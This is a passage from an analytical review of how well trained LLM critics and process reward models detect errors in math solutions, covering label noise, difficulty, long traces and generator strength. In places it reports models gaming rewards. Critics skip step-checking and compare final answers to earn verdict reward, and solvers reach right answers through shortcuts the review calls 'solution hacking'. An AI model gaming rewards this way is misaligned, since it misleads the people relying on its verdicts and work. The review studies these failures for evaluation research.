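In *Critique-RL*, which comes closer to the case of interest, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter critic on GSM8K, MATH and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra problems). Training first rewarded the critic for correct verdicts, then for both correct verdicts and successful revisions. They tested it on TheoremQA, whose questions apply theorems from mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. The table gives verdict accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

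| Generator | MATH-500 | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.4 → 93.0 | 24.4 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 80.2 → 89.2 | 23.0 → 46.6 |

The gain is more than twice as large on the unfamiliar, harder questions, but this is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the critic was probably accepting almost every solution before reinforcement learning. Its verdict accuracy then was close to the share of the R1 generator's solutions that were correct, which was 84.6% on MATH-500 and 21.6% on TheoremQA. Learning to reject some solutions would therefore raise its accuracy more on TheoremQA, where most solutions were wrong.

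After reinforcement learning, the critic was still less accurate on TheoremQA than one that always answers "incorrect", which would score 78%. It must have rejected at least 38% of the R1 generator's wrong solutions, so some of what it learned carried over, but not enough to help much. After revision, the generator's accuracy on TheoremQA was 30.4%, compared with 29.8% using the critic from before reinforcement learning.

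The outcome labels may also be unreliable. The 72-billion-parameter generator scored only 21.4% on TheoremQA, barely above the 19.4% of a 7-billion-parameter one. That suggests many solutions were marked wrong for the form of their answers rather than their reasoning. If so, the critic was sometimes right to accept them.

### SCRIT's steep fall

The results for SCRIT, a critic in RefCritic's results table, look like a strong argument for reinforcement learning. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, built SCRIT by imitation alone. They gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a correct reference solution, had it write critiques, and asked the same model whether each critique's corrected solution was valid. They then fine-tuned the model to write the critiques that passed this check, this time without seeing the reference.

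SCRIT scores 80.2 on GSM8K but only 27.8 on Omni-MATH, which is 35% of its GSM8K score. The smaller RefCritic models keep over 70% of theirs.

Most of that difference comes from the scoring. Tang, Li and colleagues gave credit for a flawed solution only if the critic both located the error to within one step and corrected the solution so that it reached a right answer, so on an olympiad problem the critic has to solve the problem itself. Even o1-mini falls from 88.0 to 38.6 under these rules, compared with a fall from 93.2 to 82.4 under the ordinary ones. RefCritic's table lists SCRIT's scores beside ordinary ones with no note that the scoring differs.

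SCRIT's untrained base model fell even more steeply, from 68.9 to 20.0. Training added 11.3 points on GSM8K, 9.1 on MATH, 7.0 on OlympiadBench and 7.8 on Omni-MATH, so the gains on olympiad problems were about two thirds as large as the gain on GSM8K. RefCritic's figure was higher, at 80–85%, but the two scoring rules are too different for the gap to count as evidence against imitation.

SCRIT's training data also leaned towards easy problems. The filter kept 91.8% of the critiques on GSM8K problems and only 27.1% of those on olympiad problems.

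### The missing control

Testing whether labels on easy problems are enough would require training the same critic three times (on GSM8K only, on MATH only, and on a full mix that includes olympiad problems) and comparing the gains on each ProcessBench subset. If the GSM8K critic gained about as much on Omni-MATH as the full-mix critic, labels on hard problems would be unnecessary, at least for problems at that level. If its gain disappeared there, RefCritic's success would depend on having olympiad problems in its training set.

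SCRIT ran a similar experiment with imitation instead of reinforcement learning. It trained several versions of its critic on 10,000 examples each, varying only the choice of problems. The scores are averages over ProcessBench and a test set from PRM800K, calculated by the paper's stricter rules.

| Training problems | Average F1 | Gain over base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | |
| Full mix | 40.2 | 2.4 |
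| GSM8K and MATH only | 38.8 | 1.0 |
| Easier problems from the mix | 42.3 | 4.5 |
| Harder problems from the mix | 38.1 | 0.3 |

A problem counted as easier if the seven models that wrote the solutions gave fewer different answers to it. Restricting the data to GSM8K and MATH removed more than half of the gain, but choosing easier problems from all nine sources nearly doubled it. The variety of sources may therefore matter more than difficulty.

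These differences are small, though. Changing which model wrote the solutions moved the score by up to a point in either direction. Because the researchers report only averages, the better score from easier problems could have come entirely from the GSM8K subset.

As of 2026, no published study of reinforcement learning seems to include all three versions. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained on a single set of problems. After critic training alone, their 7-billion-parameter model judged 82.5% of GSM8K solutions and 72.5% of OlympiadBench solutions correctly, but they don't report its verdict accuracy before training, so its gains on the two benchmarks can't be compared. *LeanPRM* used the same recipe and budget on two kinds of data, but it compared proofs with PRM800K's MATH solutions, rather than easy problems with hard ones that have known answers.

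GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems, a sixteenth of RefCritic's set, so the mix would have to shrink to match. The first round of imitation would also have to use easy problems, or the critic trained on GSM8K would see hard ones there. The biggest obstacle to the experiment is that a modern generator makes few mistakes on GSM8K. The researchers could use a weaker generator to get enough wrong solutions, but they should then use it for all three versions. Otherwise the critic trained on GSM8K would differ from the others in the kinds of mistakes it had seen as well as in problem difficulty.

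## Are answer labels more reliable on easy problems?

Outcome labels are much more reliable on easy problems. Among ProcessBench solutions with the right final answer, annotators found a flawed step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions and 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions. Rollout labels are also more reliable on problems that the labeling model usually solves. However, a strong model can recover from a bad step on an easy problem, which makes the step look sound. Easy problems also produce few mistakes for a critic to learn from.

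### Right answers with flawed reasoning

The annotations that Zheng and colleagues collected for ProcessBench show how often a "right" label hides an error.

| Problem set | Right-answer solutions with a flawed step | Best possible agreement with outcome labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 98% |
| MATH | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | 91% |
| OlympiadBench | 161 of 500 (32.2%) | 84% |
| Omni-MATH | 259 of 500 (51.8%) | 74% |

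The flaw rate was higher on harder problems for every generator, and no generator stood out as much worse than the rest.

The last column is for an imaginary critic that judges every step perfectly. If a share $p$ of solutions have right answers, and a share $f$ of those contain a flaw, the critic's verdicts match the outcome labels at a rate of

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - pf$$

The table uses $p = 1/2$, the share in ProcessBench. It assumes that every wrong answer comes from a flawed solution, that the answer checker makes no mistakes, and that the critic applies the annotators' standard. The first assumption nearly holds, since the annotators found an error in over 99% of the solutions with wrong answers.

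A critic can exceed this ceiling by ignoring the steps, solving the problem itself and comparing answers, which can match every label. Under a reward for correct verdicts, this strategy would average 1.00 on Omni-MATH, compared with 0.74 for perfect step-checking. On GSM8K the difference is less than 0.02, so a critic gains almost nothing by ignoring the steps.

Some trained critics seem to rely on the answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that four PRMs, including Math-Shepherd and Skywork, each gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

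Training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers is the usual remedy for critics that reject everything, but on hard problems it brings in more of the misleading "right" labels. If only 20% of Omni-MATH solutions had right answers, perfect step-checking would match 90% of the labels. It would match a smaller share in a balanced set.

Many of the flaws hidden behind correct answers are errors in reasoning rather than arithmetic. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorted the flaws in one model's right-answer solutions. In 232 cases the model ignored a condition that an operation requires, in 213 it relied on an unverified assumption, and in 175 it reached the answer without valid reasoning.

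### Newer generators

Newer models get more answers right, but the reasoning behind those answers is still often flawed. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students graded competition solutions from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. About half of the 117 solutions with right answers had flawed reasoning. The rate was 46% on problems from the preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad, while all 13 solutions with right answers to IMO problems were flawed.

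Mahdavi and colleagues analyzed problems shortlisted for the IMO and found even higher rates of flawed solutions among right answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that, in their analysis, only 12.5% of o1's right answers and 14.3% of o3-mini's came with fully correct solutions. These percentages match 1 in 8 and 1 in 7, so the samples may have been tiny.

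The rate also depends on which model writes the solutions. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) summarizes results from the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of over 5,000 human-graded proofs. Requiring a valid proof as well as a right answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 8% and o3's by nearly 30%. Model size doesn't seem to explain such differences. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had people check solutions to AIME problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter math model had a lower flaw rate than a general 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Using a reward model to choose the best of many solutions didn't remove the flaws.

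Rewarding a solver for right answers doesn't seem to remove flaws from its solutions either. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter solver by reinforcement learning and used Qwen3-32B to look for flaws in its solutions. Throughout training, about 30% of the solutions with right answers were flawed, even as the solver's accuracy rose steadily. In a separate test, flaws were most common on problems that the solver rarely got right, so the rate of flaws may depend on how hard a problem is for the model solving it.

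*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent measurement of "solution hacking", in which a model reaches the right answer by guessing, searching or another shortcut instead of the reasoning the problem is meant to test. For models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the rate was 2.2% on common problems, 28.3% on olympiad-level ones and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

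Some hacked solutions contain no errors, though. In one example, the task was to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the number's sixth root, tested odd numbers near it for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a hack, but it proves the answer, because a number has only one prime factorization.

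The automatic judge caught only 61% of the hacks that experts confirmed, and the published rates imply that experts disagreed with about a third of its flags.

All these rates depend on how strict the graders were, so comparing them doesn't show whether newer models are better or worse than ProcessBench's generators. The evidence that the rates rise with difficulty is stronger, because several teams found this with different models and grading standards.

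### Rollout labels

Rollout labels have the same problem, because a continuation counts as a success if its final answer is right, however bad the reasoning. They also add errors when the model often fails to finish from a sound step. The usual rule marks a step "wrong" only if all eight continuations fail. If the model succeeds 5% of the time from a sound step, the rule has a 66% chance of marking that step wrong. At a success rate of 80%, the chance is about one in 390,000 ($0.2^8$).

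More continuations would make the labels more accurate on sound steps but less accurate on flawed ones. With 59 continuations, a sound step with a 5% success rate would get a "wrong" label only 5% of the time. But if 5% of continuations from a flawed step also reach the correct answer, that step would get a "right" label 95% of the time, up from 34% with eight continuations.

A model is more likely to recover from a flawed step and reach the correct answer when the problem is easy. If a strong model recovers 30% of the time, at least one of eight continuations will reach the correct answer in 94% of cases, and the flawed step will be labeled "right".

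*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) made rollout labels for ProcessBench solutions and compared them with the annotators' labels. The two disagreed about the first error in 51.8% of solutions when Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the continuations, and in 56.2% when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did. Labels that flagged an error too early were concentrated on problems the model rarely solved. For the Qwen model, labels that flagged an error too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved. Overall, the labels were still most accurate on problems with high solve rates.

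Using a larger model to label steps doesn't necessarily make the labels more accurate. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared rollout labels from seven Qwen models with human step labels from PRM800K. The labels matched 61% to 67% of the time, and a general 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse (63%) than a 1.5-billion-parameter math model (66%). Xie and colleagues then used a 7-billion-parameter model to look for continuations that explicitly corrected the step being labeled, and stopped counting those as successes. A process reward model (PRM) trained on the corrected labels scored 28.5 on Omni-MATH, up from 19.9. Further training, in which the PRM softened labels that differed strongly from its own predictions, raised the score to 42.8.

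Ding, Shi and colleagues instead used the solve rate to clean the labels. They started with MATH problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter labeling model:

1. Keep solutions only from problems that the labeling model solves often enough. Use the ones with right answers as sound examples, without checking their steps.
2. For the wrong-answer solutions, run eight continuations from each step until none succeeds.
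3. Divide each step's success rate by the problem's overall solve rate, with a maximum of 1, and use the result as a soft label for the steps just before the flagged one. This allows for the tendency of rollouts to flag errors slightly too late.

The resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM had an F1 score of 46.5 on Omni-MATH. The same base model scored 19.8 when trained on 860,000 solutions with ordinary rollout labels, and 44.3 when trained on human marks. By this measure, cleaner labels on problems that a small model can often solve were about as useful for finding olympiad errors as human marks on MATH. But this PRM wrongly rejected far more correct solutions, accepting only 53% of those in Omni-MATH, compared with 86% for the PRM trained on human marks.

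### Keeping labels that two methods agree on

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues started with 3 million labeled solutions and kept only those where rollouts and a model judge agreed on the first error. This consensus filtering left 1.5 million solutions, on which they trained two PRMs called Qwen2.5-Math-PRM.

Pala and colleagues used a similar filter to add about 55,000 rollout-labeled solutions to their human-marked data. They kept only the steps where a reasoning model's judgment matched the rollout label. The table gives first-error F1.

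| PRM | Labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-Base, 7B | Cleaned rollouts | 73.8 | 61.7 | 45.2 | 46.5 |
| PathFinder-PRM, 7B (Pala and colleagues) | Human marks and filtered rollouts | 77.9 | 75.3 | 65.0 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | Filtered rollouts | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | Filtered rollouts | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |

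The filter works partly by removing solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. When the judge objects to a step but continuations from it still reach the right answer, the two methods disagree and the filter discards the solution. The critic's training data therefore contains few such solutions labeled "sound". On ProcessBench, the 7-billion-parameter version located the error in 56% of the Omni-MATH solutions that had a right answer and a flaw, compared with 1% for the same base model trained on Math-Shepherd's unfiltered rollout labels.

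These critics learned from the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as well as from final answers, but they did more than copy it. When Zheng and colleagues prompted the judge as a critic, it scored 52.2 on Omni-MATH, 14 points below the smaller PRM.

Filtering probably shifts the training set toward easier problems, as it did for SCRIT, because rollouts and judges are both less reliable on hard ones.

### Cleaner labels but fewer mistakes

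Strong generators make few mistakes on easy problems. In the SCAN experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved 95.6% of GSM8K problems, 83.6% of MATH problems and 40.6% of OlympiadBench problems with one attempt each. Suppose it writes 1,000 solutions for each set, and a developer keeps as many as possible while balancing right and wrong answers. If ProcessBench's flaw rates apply to this generator, the result is roughly:

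| Problem set | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Size of balanced set | "Right" labels that hide a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44 | 88 | 2 |
| MATH | 164 | 328 | 31 |
| OlympiadBench | 594 | 812 | 131 |

OlympiadBench yields nine times as many training examples as GSM8K, but 16% of them have a misleading label, compared with 2% for GSM8K. MATH is in between on both measures. Ding, Shi and colleagues found that adding GSM8K to their MATH data helped somewhat, but collecting the mistakes took more computing. Adding synthetic math problems made the critic much worse, probably because many were unsolvable or had wrong reference answers.

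A developer can get more mistakes by sampling more GSM8K solutions, but they will still be the kinds of mistakes that GSM8K problems allow. A word problem about splitting 100 dollars gives a generator little opportunity to assume what it should prove, or to generalize from three cases to all integers. Guo and colleagues included both errors in their categories for competition solutions.

A small test by Ding, Shi and colleagues suggests that the type of error matters. They sorted 60 ProcessBench errors by type, and their PRM caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones. With 20 errors of each type, some of the difference could be chance. But we would expect this pattern if the problems a small model can usually solve produce mostly calculation slips.

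## Do critics cope with longer solutions?

Critics do worse on long solutions, especially on the thousands of tokens that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. It is unclear how much of this comes from length, because long solutions usually belong to harder problems and reasoning traces are much messier than finished write-ups. No published mathematics experiment seems to vary length alone.

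### Small error rates add up

If a critic wrongly flags each sound step with probability 3%, independently of the others, it passes a sound solution of $n$ steps with probability $0.97^n$. That is 86% at 5 steps, 76% at 9 and 40% at 30. To pass 90% of sound 30-step solutions, it could wrongly flag only about one sound step in 285.

False alarms also make this critic less accurate on flawed solutions. If the first error is in the 20th step, it has only a 56% chance of reaching that step without a false alarm, so it often flags an earlier, correct step even if it would have recognized the real error.

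ProcessBench (Zheng et al.) hardly tests whether critics cope with longer solutions, because its solutions average about 5 steps on GSM8K and 7 to 9 on the olympiad sets. If a critic wrongly flagged 3% of correct steps, the extra steps would lower its accuracy on error-free solutions by about 10 points.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that critics tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, 39.1% of false rejections involved a mistake in the critic's own answer. Such false alarms depend on the problem and need not become more likely with each extra step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes an overall tendency in critics to accept or reject steps. If that tendency varies from one solution to the next, false alarms will cluster in particular solutions.

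A critic passes more long, sound solutions when its false alarms cluster in some solutions. Suppose it flags no sound steps in half of the solutions and 6% of sound steps in the rest. The average is still 3%, but the critic passes 58% of sound 30-step solutions, compared with 40% if the rate were 3% in every solution. For 5-step solutions, the increase is less than one percentage point.

A rough test on real proofs suggests that repeated checks reject fewer sound proofs than they would if their mistakes were independent. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini check each proof whole, then in halves, then in quarters, and rejected it if any check found a flaw. A single check accepted 92.3% of the sound proofs. Seven independent checks with that acceptance rate would accept 57%, but the full procedure accepted 85.7%. The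 comparison is loose because the later checks read only part of the proof and short proofs got fewer than seven checks. Some of the proofs labelled sound also contained errors that the annotators had missed, and several checks would naturally catch the same error.

The independence assumption can also make the figures too optimistic. If a critic loses track of what earlier steps established, its false-alarm rate will rise as the solution goes on, so a 3% rate measured on short solutions will be too low for long ones.

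### Length and difficulty are only loosely linked

*Too long; didn't solve* (2026) compared the length of each problem's reference solution with how often models failed on the problem. The rank correlation was 0.32, so many hard problems have short solutions and many easier ones have long ones. It should therefore be possible to separate length from difficulty.

In one experiment, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, had a language model make solution steps wordier without changing their meaning, then scored both versions with the same PRM. The wordier versions got higher scores. Correcting for this bias raised best-of-16 accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 44.8% to 49.2% with a 70-billion-parameter Llama generator, and cut the average length of the chosen solutions from 556 to 313 tokens.

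So length alone can bias a PRM. But the experiment made the steps longer instead of adding more of them, and the bias was towards approval. That would make a PRM miss errors in wordy solutions, which is a different problem from accumulating false alarms.

### DeltaBench

He, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced DeltaBench, the main test on long reasoning traces, in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* It contains 1,236 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 562 of them on mathematics. The average trace has 4,418 tokens and the longest has 13,246.

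Splitting a trace at its line breaks can produce hundreds of tiny steps, so for DeltaBench, GPT-4 grouped the steps into sections that each cover one subtask, about 16 per trace. Annotators with graduate degrees then marked which sections contained errors, which were useful, and whether any self-checking in them worked. The researchers had screened for traces that were likely to be wrong, so the dataset provides little evidence of how often critics reject a trace with no errors.

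The critic has to find every wrong section, not just the first. The score is the ordinary F1 for wrong sections, calculated for each trace and then averaged, so it can't be compared with ProcessBench scores.

| Critic | All traces | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.8 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o | 30.9 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.4 | 24.2 |
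| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 26.4 | 24.2 |
| o1-mini | 19.9 | 16.7 |
| Skywork 7B | 2.2 | 0.8 |

These scores are poor, and their order is strange, with o1-mini near the bottom even though it easily beat GPT-4o on ProcessBench. The results partly reflect failures to follow instructions. He, Li and colleagues found that the small R1-Distill models often answered the question instead of criticizing the trace, and that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes ignored the instructions too.

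The gap between PRMs and prompted critics also depends on the cut-off used for PRM scores. The researchers counted a section as wrong if its PRM score was more than one standard deviation below the mean. When they instead flagged the lowest 5% of scores, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM rose to 46.5, above GPT-4-turbo. They thought this rule made the PRMs look better than they are because it forces them to flag a fixed share of the material.

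The prompted critics' F1 fell as traces got longer. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did well on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, but every prompted critic did markedly worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000. The PRMs scored lower, but their F1 stayed roughly level. He, Li and colleagues attribute this to PRMs scoring sections in order, whereas a prompted critic processes the whole trace at once.

Difficulty wasn't held fixed, and longer traces probably come from harder problems. But the PRMs judged the same traces, so if harder mathematics were the only cause, their scores should have fallen too, unless they were already too low to fall much. Skywork's scores clearly were that low, but this explanation is weaker for the Qwen PRMs. The result is therefore modest evidence that length itself hurts the performance of critics that read the whole trace at once.

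The models in the table are old. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6-Astra located errors in wrong reasoning traces without seeing the reference answers, and a second model confirmed 42 of 48 sampled locations. This suggests that most of the errors it reports are real, but doesn't show how many it missed or how it would judge a correct trace. Models still struggle with other kinds of long input. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that the strongest general models located the first mistake in only a minority of long agent runs and flagged too many errors.

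### Wrong steps that get repaired

Reasoning traces also contain material that a finished solution leaves out. In DeltaBench, 27% of sections were redundant, and about two thirds of the models' attempts to check their own work achieved nothing. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) analyzed 6,000 traces on AIME problems and distinguished between traces that fix a local mistake and move on, and traces that keep revising long after useful progress has slowed.

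The first error is harder to define when a solution corrects its own mistakes. Suppose a reasoning model working on the earlier $\cos 568^\circ$ problem makes the same slip, writing $\cos 208^\circ = \cos(-28^\circ)$, then tests the identity on another angle, notices the missing minus sign and reaches the right answer, 152. A critic told to find the first wrong step should flag the slip, but a critic choosing among solutions should accept this one.

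Most PRM training data has no label for this situation. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which trains a PRM from outcome labels alone, counts a partial solution as wrong from its first error onwards, whatever comes later. That definition suits tidy solutions, where later steps usually build on the mistake.

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) measured how corrected errors affect the judgments of existing PRMs. It used two sets of solutions with right answers, one with no errors and one with errors that the model later corrected. The table shows the share of each set that each PRM judged correct.

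| PRM | No errors | Repaired errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork 7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 79% | 27% |

All three PRMs rejected more of the repaired solutions. Whether those rejections are mistakes depends on what the critic is for, but a developer who used Math-Shepherd to filter training data would discard most solutions in which the model had corrected its own error.

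### Critics built for long traces

Yang, He and colleagues changed the labeling rules so that a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier error, but right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. They had a reasoning model apply these rules to traces on MATH and older AIME problems, and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 1.7 million labeled samples. Its ordinary F1 for judging individual steps was 82.8, compared with 76.8 for the best existing PRM. The new PRM had an advantage because the test traces came from the same generator as its training traces.

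A comparison on a shared set of about a million steps avoids that problem. When the PRM chose among 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, it was right 78.6% of the time when trained on the new labels and 76.0% when trained on rollout labels. Rollout labels are particularly unreliable on long solutions. Rollout labels from two different models matched on only 79% of steps, and less often as solutions grew longer. Generating them for the million steps also took about 23,000 GPU-hours.

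In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM to score both the trace and the final write-up. The training score for each step in the trace combines its similarity to the final write-up, GPT-4o's judgment of its logic, and its fit with the step before. For the whole trace, GPT-4o extracts the general strategy, another model tries to solve the problem by following that strategy, and the score is the share of right answers.

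In one test, the PRM picked 1,000 of 59,000 traces for fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model, which then scored 84.8% on MATH-500. Traces picked by people gave 78.8%, and those picked by the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM gave 77.0%. So this PRM is good at finding traces worth learning from. This doesn't show that it is good at finding errors, since it may give a valid but abandoned attempt a low score just for not resembling the final write-up.

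A simpler remedy is to have the critic check a short rewrite of the solution instead of the messy trace. Wu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each trace as a linear solution, keeping only the steps that contribute to the answer, and trained a 32-billion-parameter critic to judge these summaries. Experts annotated over 40,000 of them, focusing on those the current critic judged least consistently. On a held-out set, the critic scored an F1 of 83.1 for judging whether a solution was sound, compared with 75.5 for its base model and 76.3 for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview.

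People supplied the labels, so this critic isn't evidence about outcome labels. Its verdict also applies only to the summary, and a summarizer can make a flawed trace look sound by fixing a gap or dropping the paragraph that contains it.

### From short solutions to long ones

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing whether critics transfer from short solutions to long ones. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on critiques of PRM800K steps, filtered using human labels, then improved it through a game in which a "sneaky" model rewrites a correct step to contain a subtle error and the critic tries to catch it. A rewritten step counts as wrong only if no continuation from it reaches the right answer and at least 75% of continuations from the original step do.

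All the training solutions were short. The researchers tested the critic on single steps from PRM800K and from DeltaBench's math traces, with equal numbers of right and wrong steps, so guessing would score 50%.

| Critic | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no critic training | 52.8 | 48.2 |
| SPC before the game | 71.0 | 54.9 |
| SPC after the game | 75.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 73.6 | 58.5 |

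In total, SPC gained 23.0 points over its base model on the short solutions and 12.3 on the long traces, so about half of the gain carried over. The game itself helped slightly more on DeltaBench, but mainly by making the critic more willing to accept steps. After the game, the critic accepted 68% of the correct steps, up from 46%, but caught 53% of the wrong ones, down from 64%.

The halved gain can't be attributed to length, because DeltaBench adds AIME and olympiad problems to the MATH problems used in PRM800K, and the solutions come from different generators. GenRM's word-list test lengthened a task without making each operation harder, but there seems to be no equivalent for mathematics.

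Zou and colleagues come close to testing the effect of length in one comparison, which keeps the problems and generators the same. When the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM selected training data by scoring the final write-ups instead of the traces, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.8% on MATH-500 and from 33.3% to 36.7% on AIME 2024, a difference of one problem on the latter. The write-ups are tidier as well as shorter, so length may not explain the gains, and fine-tuning results measure a critic only indirectly. A better test would be to mark the same error in a long trace and in its summary, then check whether the same critic finds it in both.

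### Room to write

A critic also needs to write enough to cover a long solution. Tang, Xiang and colleagues got 500-token critiques before reinforcement learning and 3,500-token critiques afterwards. On an average DeltaBench trace, the shorter critiques would have 31 tokens for each section, barely enough to restate the claim, while the longer ones would have about 220.

No published experiment seems to cap critique length on long math solutions, but *Aletheia* (2026) varied the cap when training critics of computer code. Those allowed up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning did best overall, and *Aletheia* calls such reasoning crucial for easy-to-hard transfer. But critics of every size did much worse on the hard test set, so a higher cap doesn't remove the effect of difficulty.

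Splitting the solution is another way to give each part more attention. GPT-5-mini rejected 84% of flawed proofs with the whole-halves-quarters method, up from about 68% with one check. Huang and colleagues found this more efficient than having the model reason longer in a single critique.

The value of the extra checks depends on the critic. The researchers reviewed 20 proofs that annotators had passed but GPT-5-mini had rejected, and found that only 4 of its objections were baseless, compared with 18 of 20 for the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B.

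## Do stronger generators make errors that critics miss?

Critics miss a much larger share of the errors that stronger generators make, even on the same problems. In *Variation in Verification*, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions to math problems but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. The critics in that study were prompted but not trained to critique. The closest experiment on trained critics also found lower accuracy on stronger generators' work, though much of that drop seems to come from unfamiliarity.

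### Fifteen models judging one another

Zhou and colleagues separated problem difficulty from generator strength, which rise together in ProcessBench. They had 15 general models, from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, attempt the same 2,347 math problems 64 times each. The problems came from eight sets, including GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and the AIME. Every model then judged solutions from all 15 generators, including its own. For each problem, they sampled eight solutions from each generator, half of them correct where possible.

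The difficulty of a problem $x$ depends on how often the models solve it:

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{15} \sum_{G} p_G(x)$$

Here $p_G(x)$ is the share of generator $G$'s 64 solutions that reach the right answer, so a low $d$ means a hard problem. The researchers found the same trends when they estimated difficulty without labels, using how much a small model's answers varied between attempts.

### Rejecting correct solutions

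As problems got harder, critics accepted a smaller share of the correct solutions. This held for every model family. The share of wrong solutions that critics rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues blame the critics' habit of solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to Alice's. What is the chance that the bags end up with the same contents? After Alice's move, Bob has six balls, two of them the same color. Returning either of those two makes the contents match, so the chance is 2/6, or 1/3.

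Qwen2.5-3B got this right. GPT-4o, as the critic, insisted that Bob had to return one specific ball, arrived at 1/5, and rejected the solution. (One ball out of six would be 1/6, so its answer didn't even follow from its own mistake.)

The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's critiques of 5,000 correct solutions at each level of difficulty, and found such mistakes in 39.1% of wrongful rejections on hard problems. That leaves most of the rejections unexplained. The definition was also loose enough to include a critic that had only misread one step, because any claim about what is true in the problem counted as a partial solution.

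Some of the rejections counted as wrongful may also be right. The study treats a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, but solutions that reach the correct answer to a hard problem often contain a flawed step.

The flat rejection rate for wrong solutions is also hard to interpret. Strong generators rarely fail on easy problems, so wrong solutions to those problems come disproportionately from weak generators, whose errors are easier to catch. This should raise the rejection rate on easy problems. If the rate is still flat, another factor may have offset this effect, and comparing easy and hard problems within each generator could give a different result.

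### Errors without surface signs

Zhou and colleagues compared the generators only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, using one wrong solution per problem from each. The fall from 68% to 17% therefore can't come from stronger generators failing on harder problems. Nearly all the critics showed the same trend, as did the much larger Qwen3-235B, and the trend persisted under two quite different prompts.

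In another example, Paul and Jesse each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Only 2 is even, so the sum is even if both pick 2 (1 case in 36) or neither does (25 cases). The probability is 26/36, or 13/18.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added in the 10 cases with an odd sum and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B noticed the contradiction, worked out the correct answer of 13/18, and rejected the solution. GPT-4o forgot that both could pick 2, but reasoned consistently from there to 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B repeated this mistake in its critique and accepted the solution, even though it had found the correct answer when checking Llama's solution.

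A critic that always solved the problem first would reject every wrong solution to a problem it could solve, so its rejection rate would be at least as high as its solve rate. If Qwen2.5-72B worked this way, it could reject only 17% of Qwen3-32B's errors by failing at least 83% of those problems and nearly always reaching the same wrong answer as Qwen3-32B. It seems more likely that the critic often just follows the written argument and finds no error.

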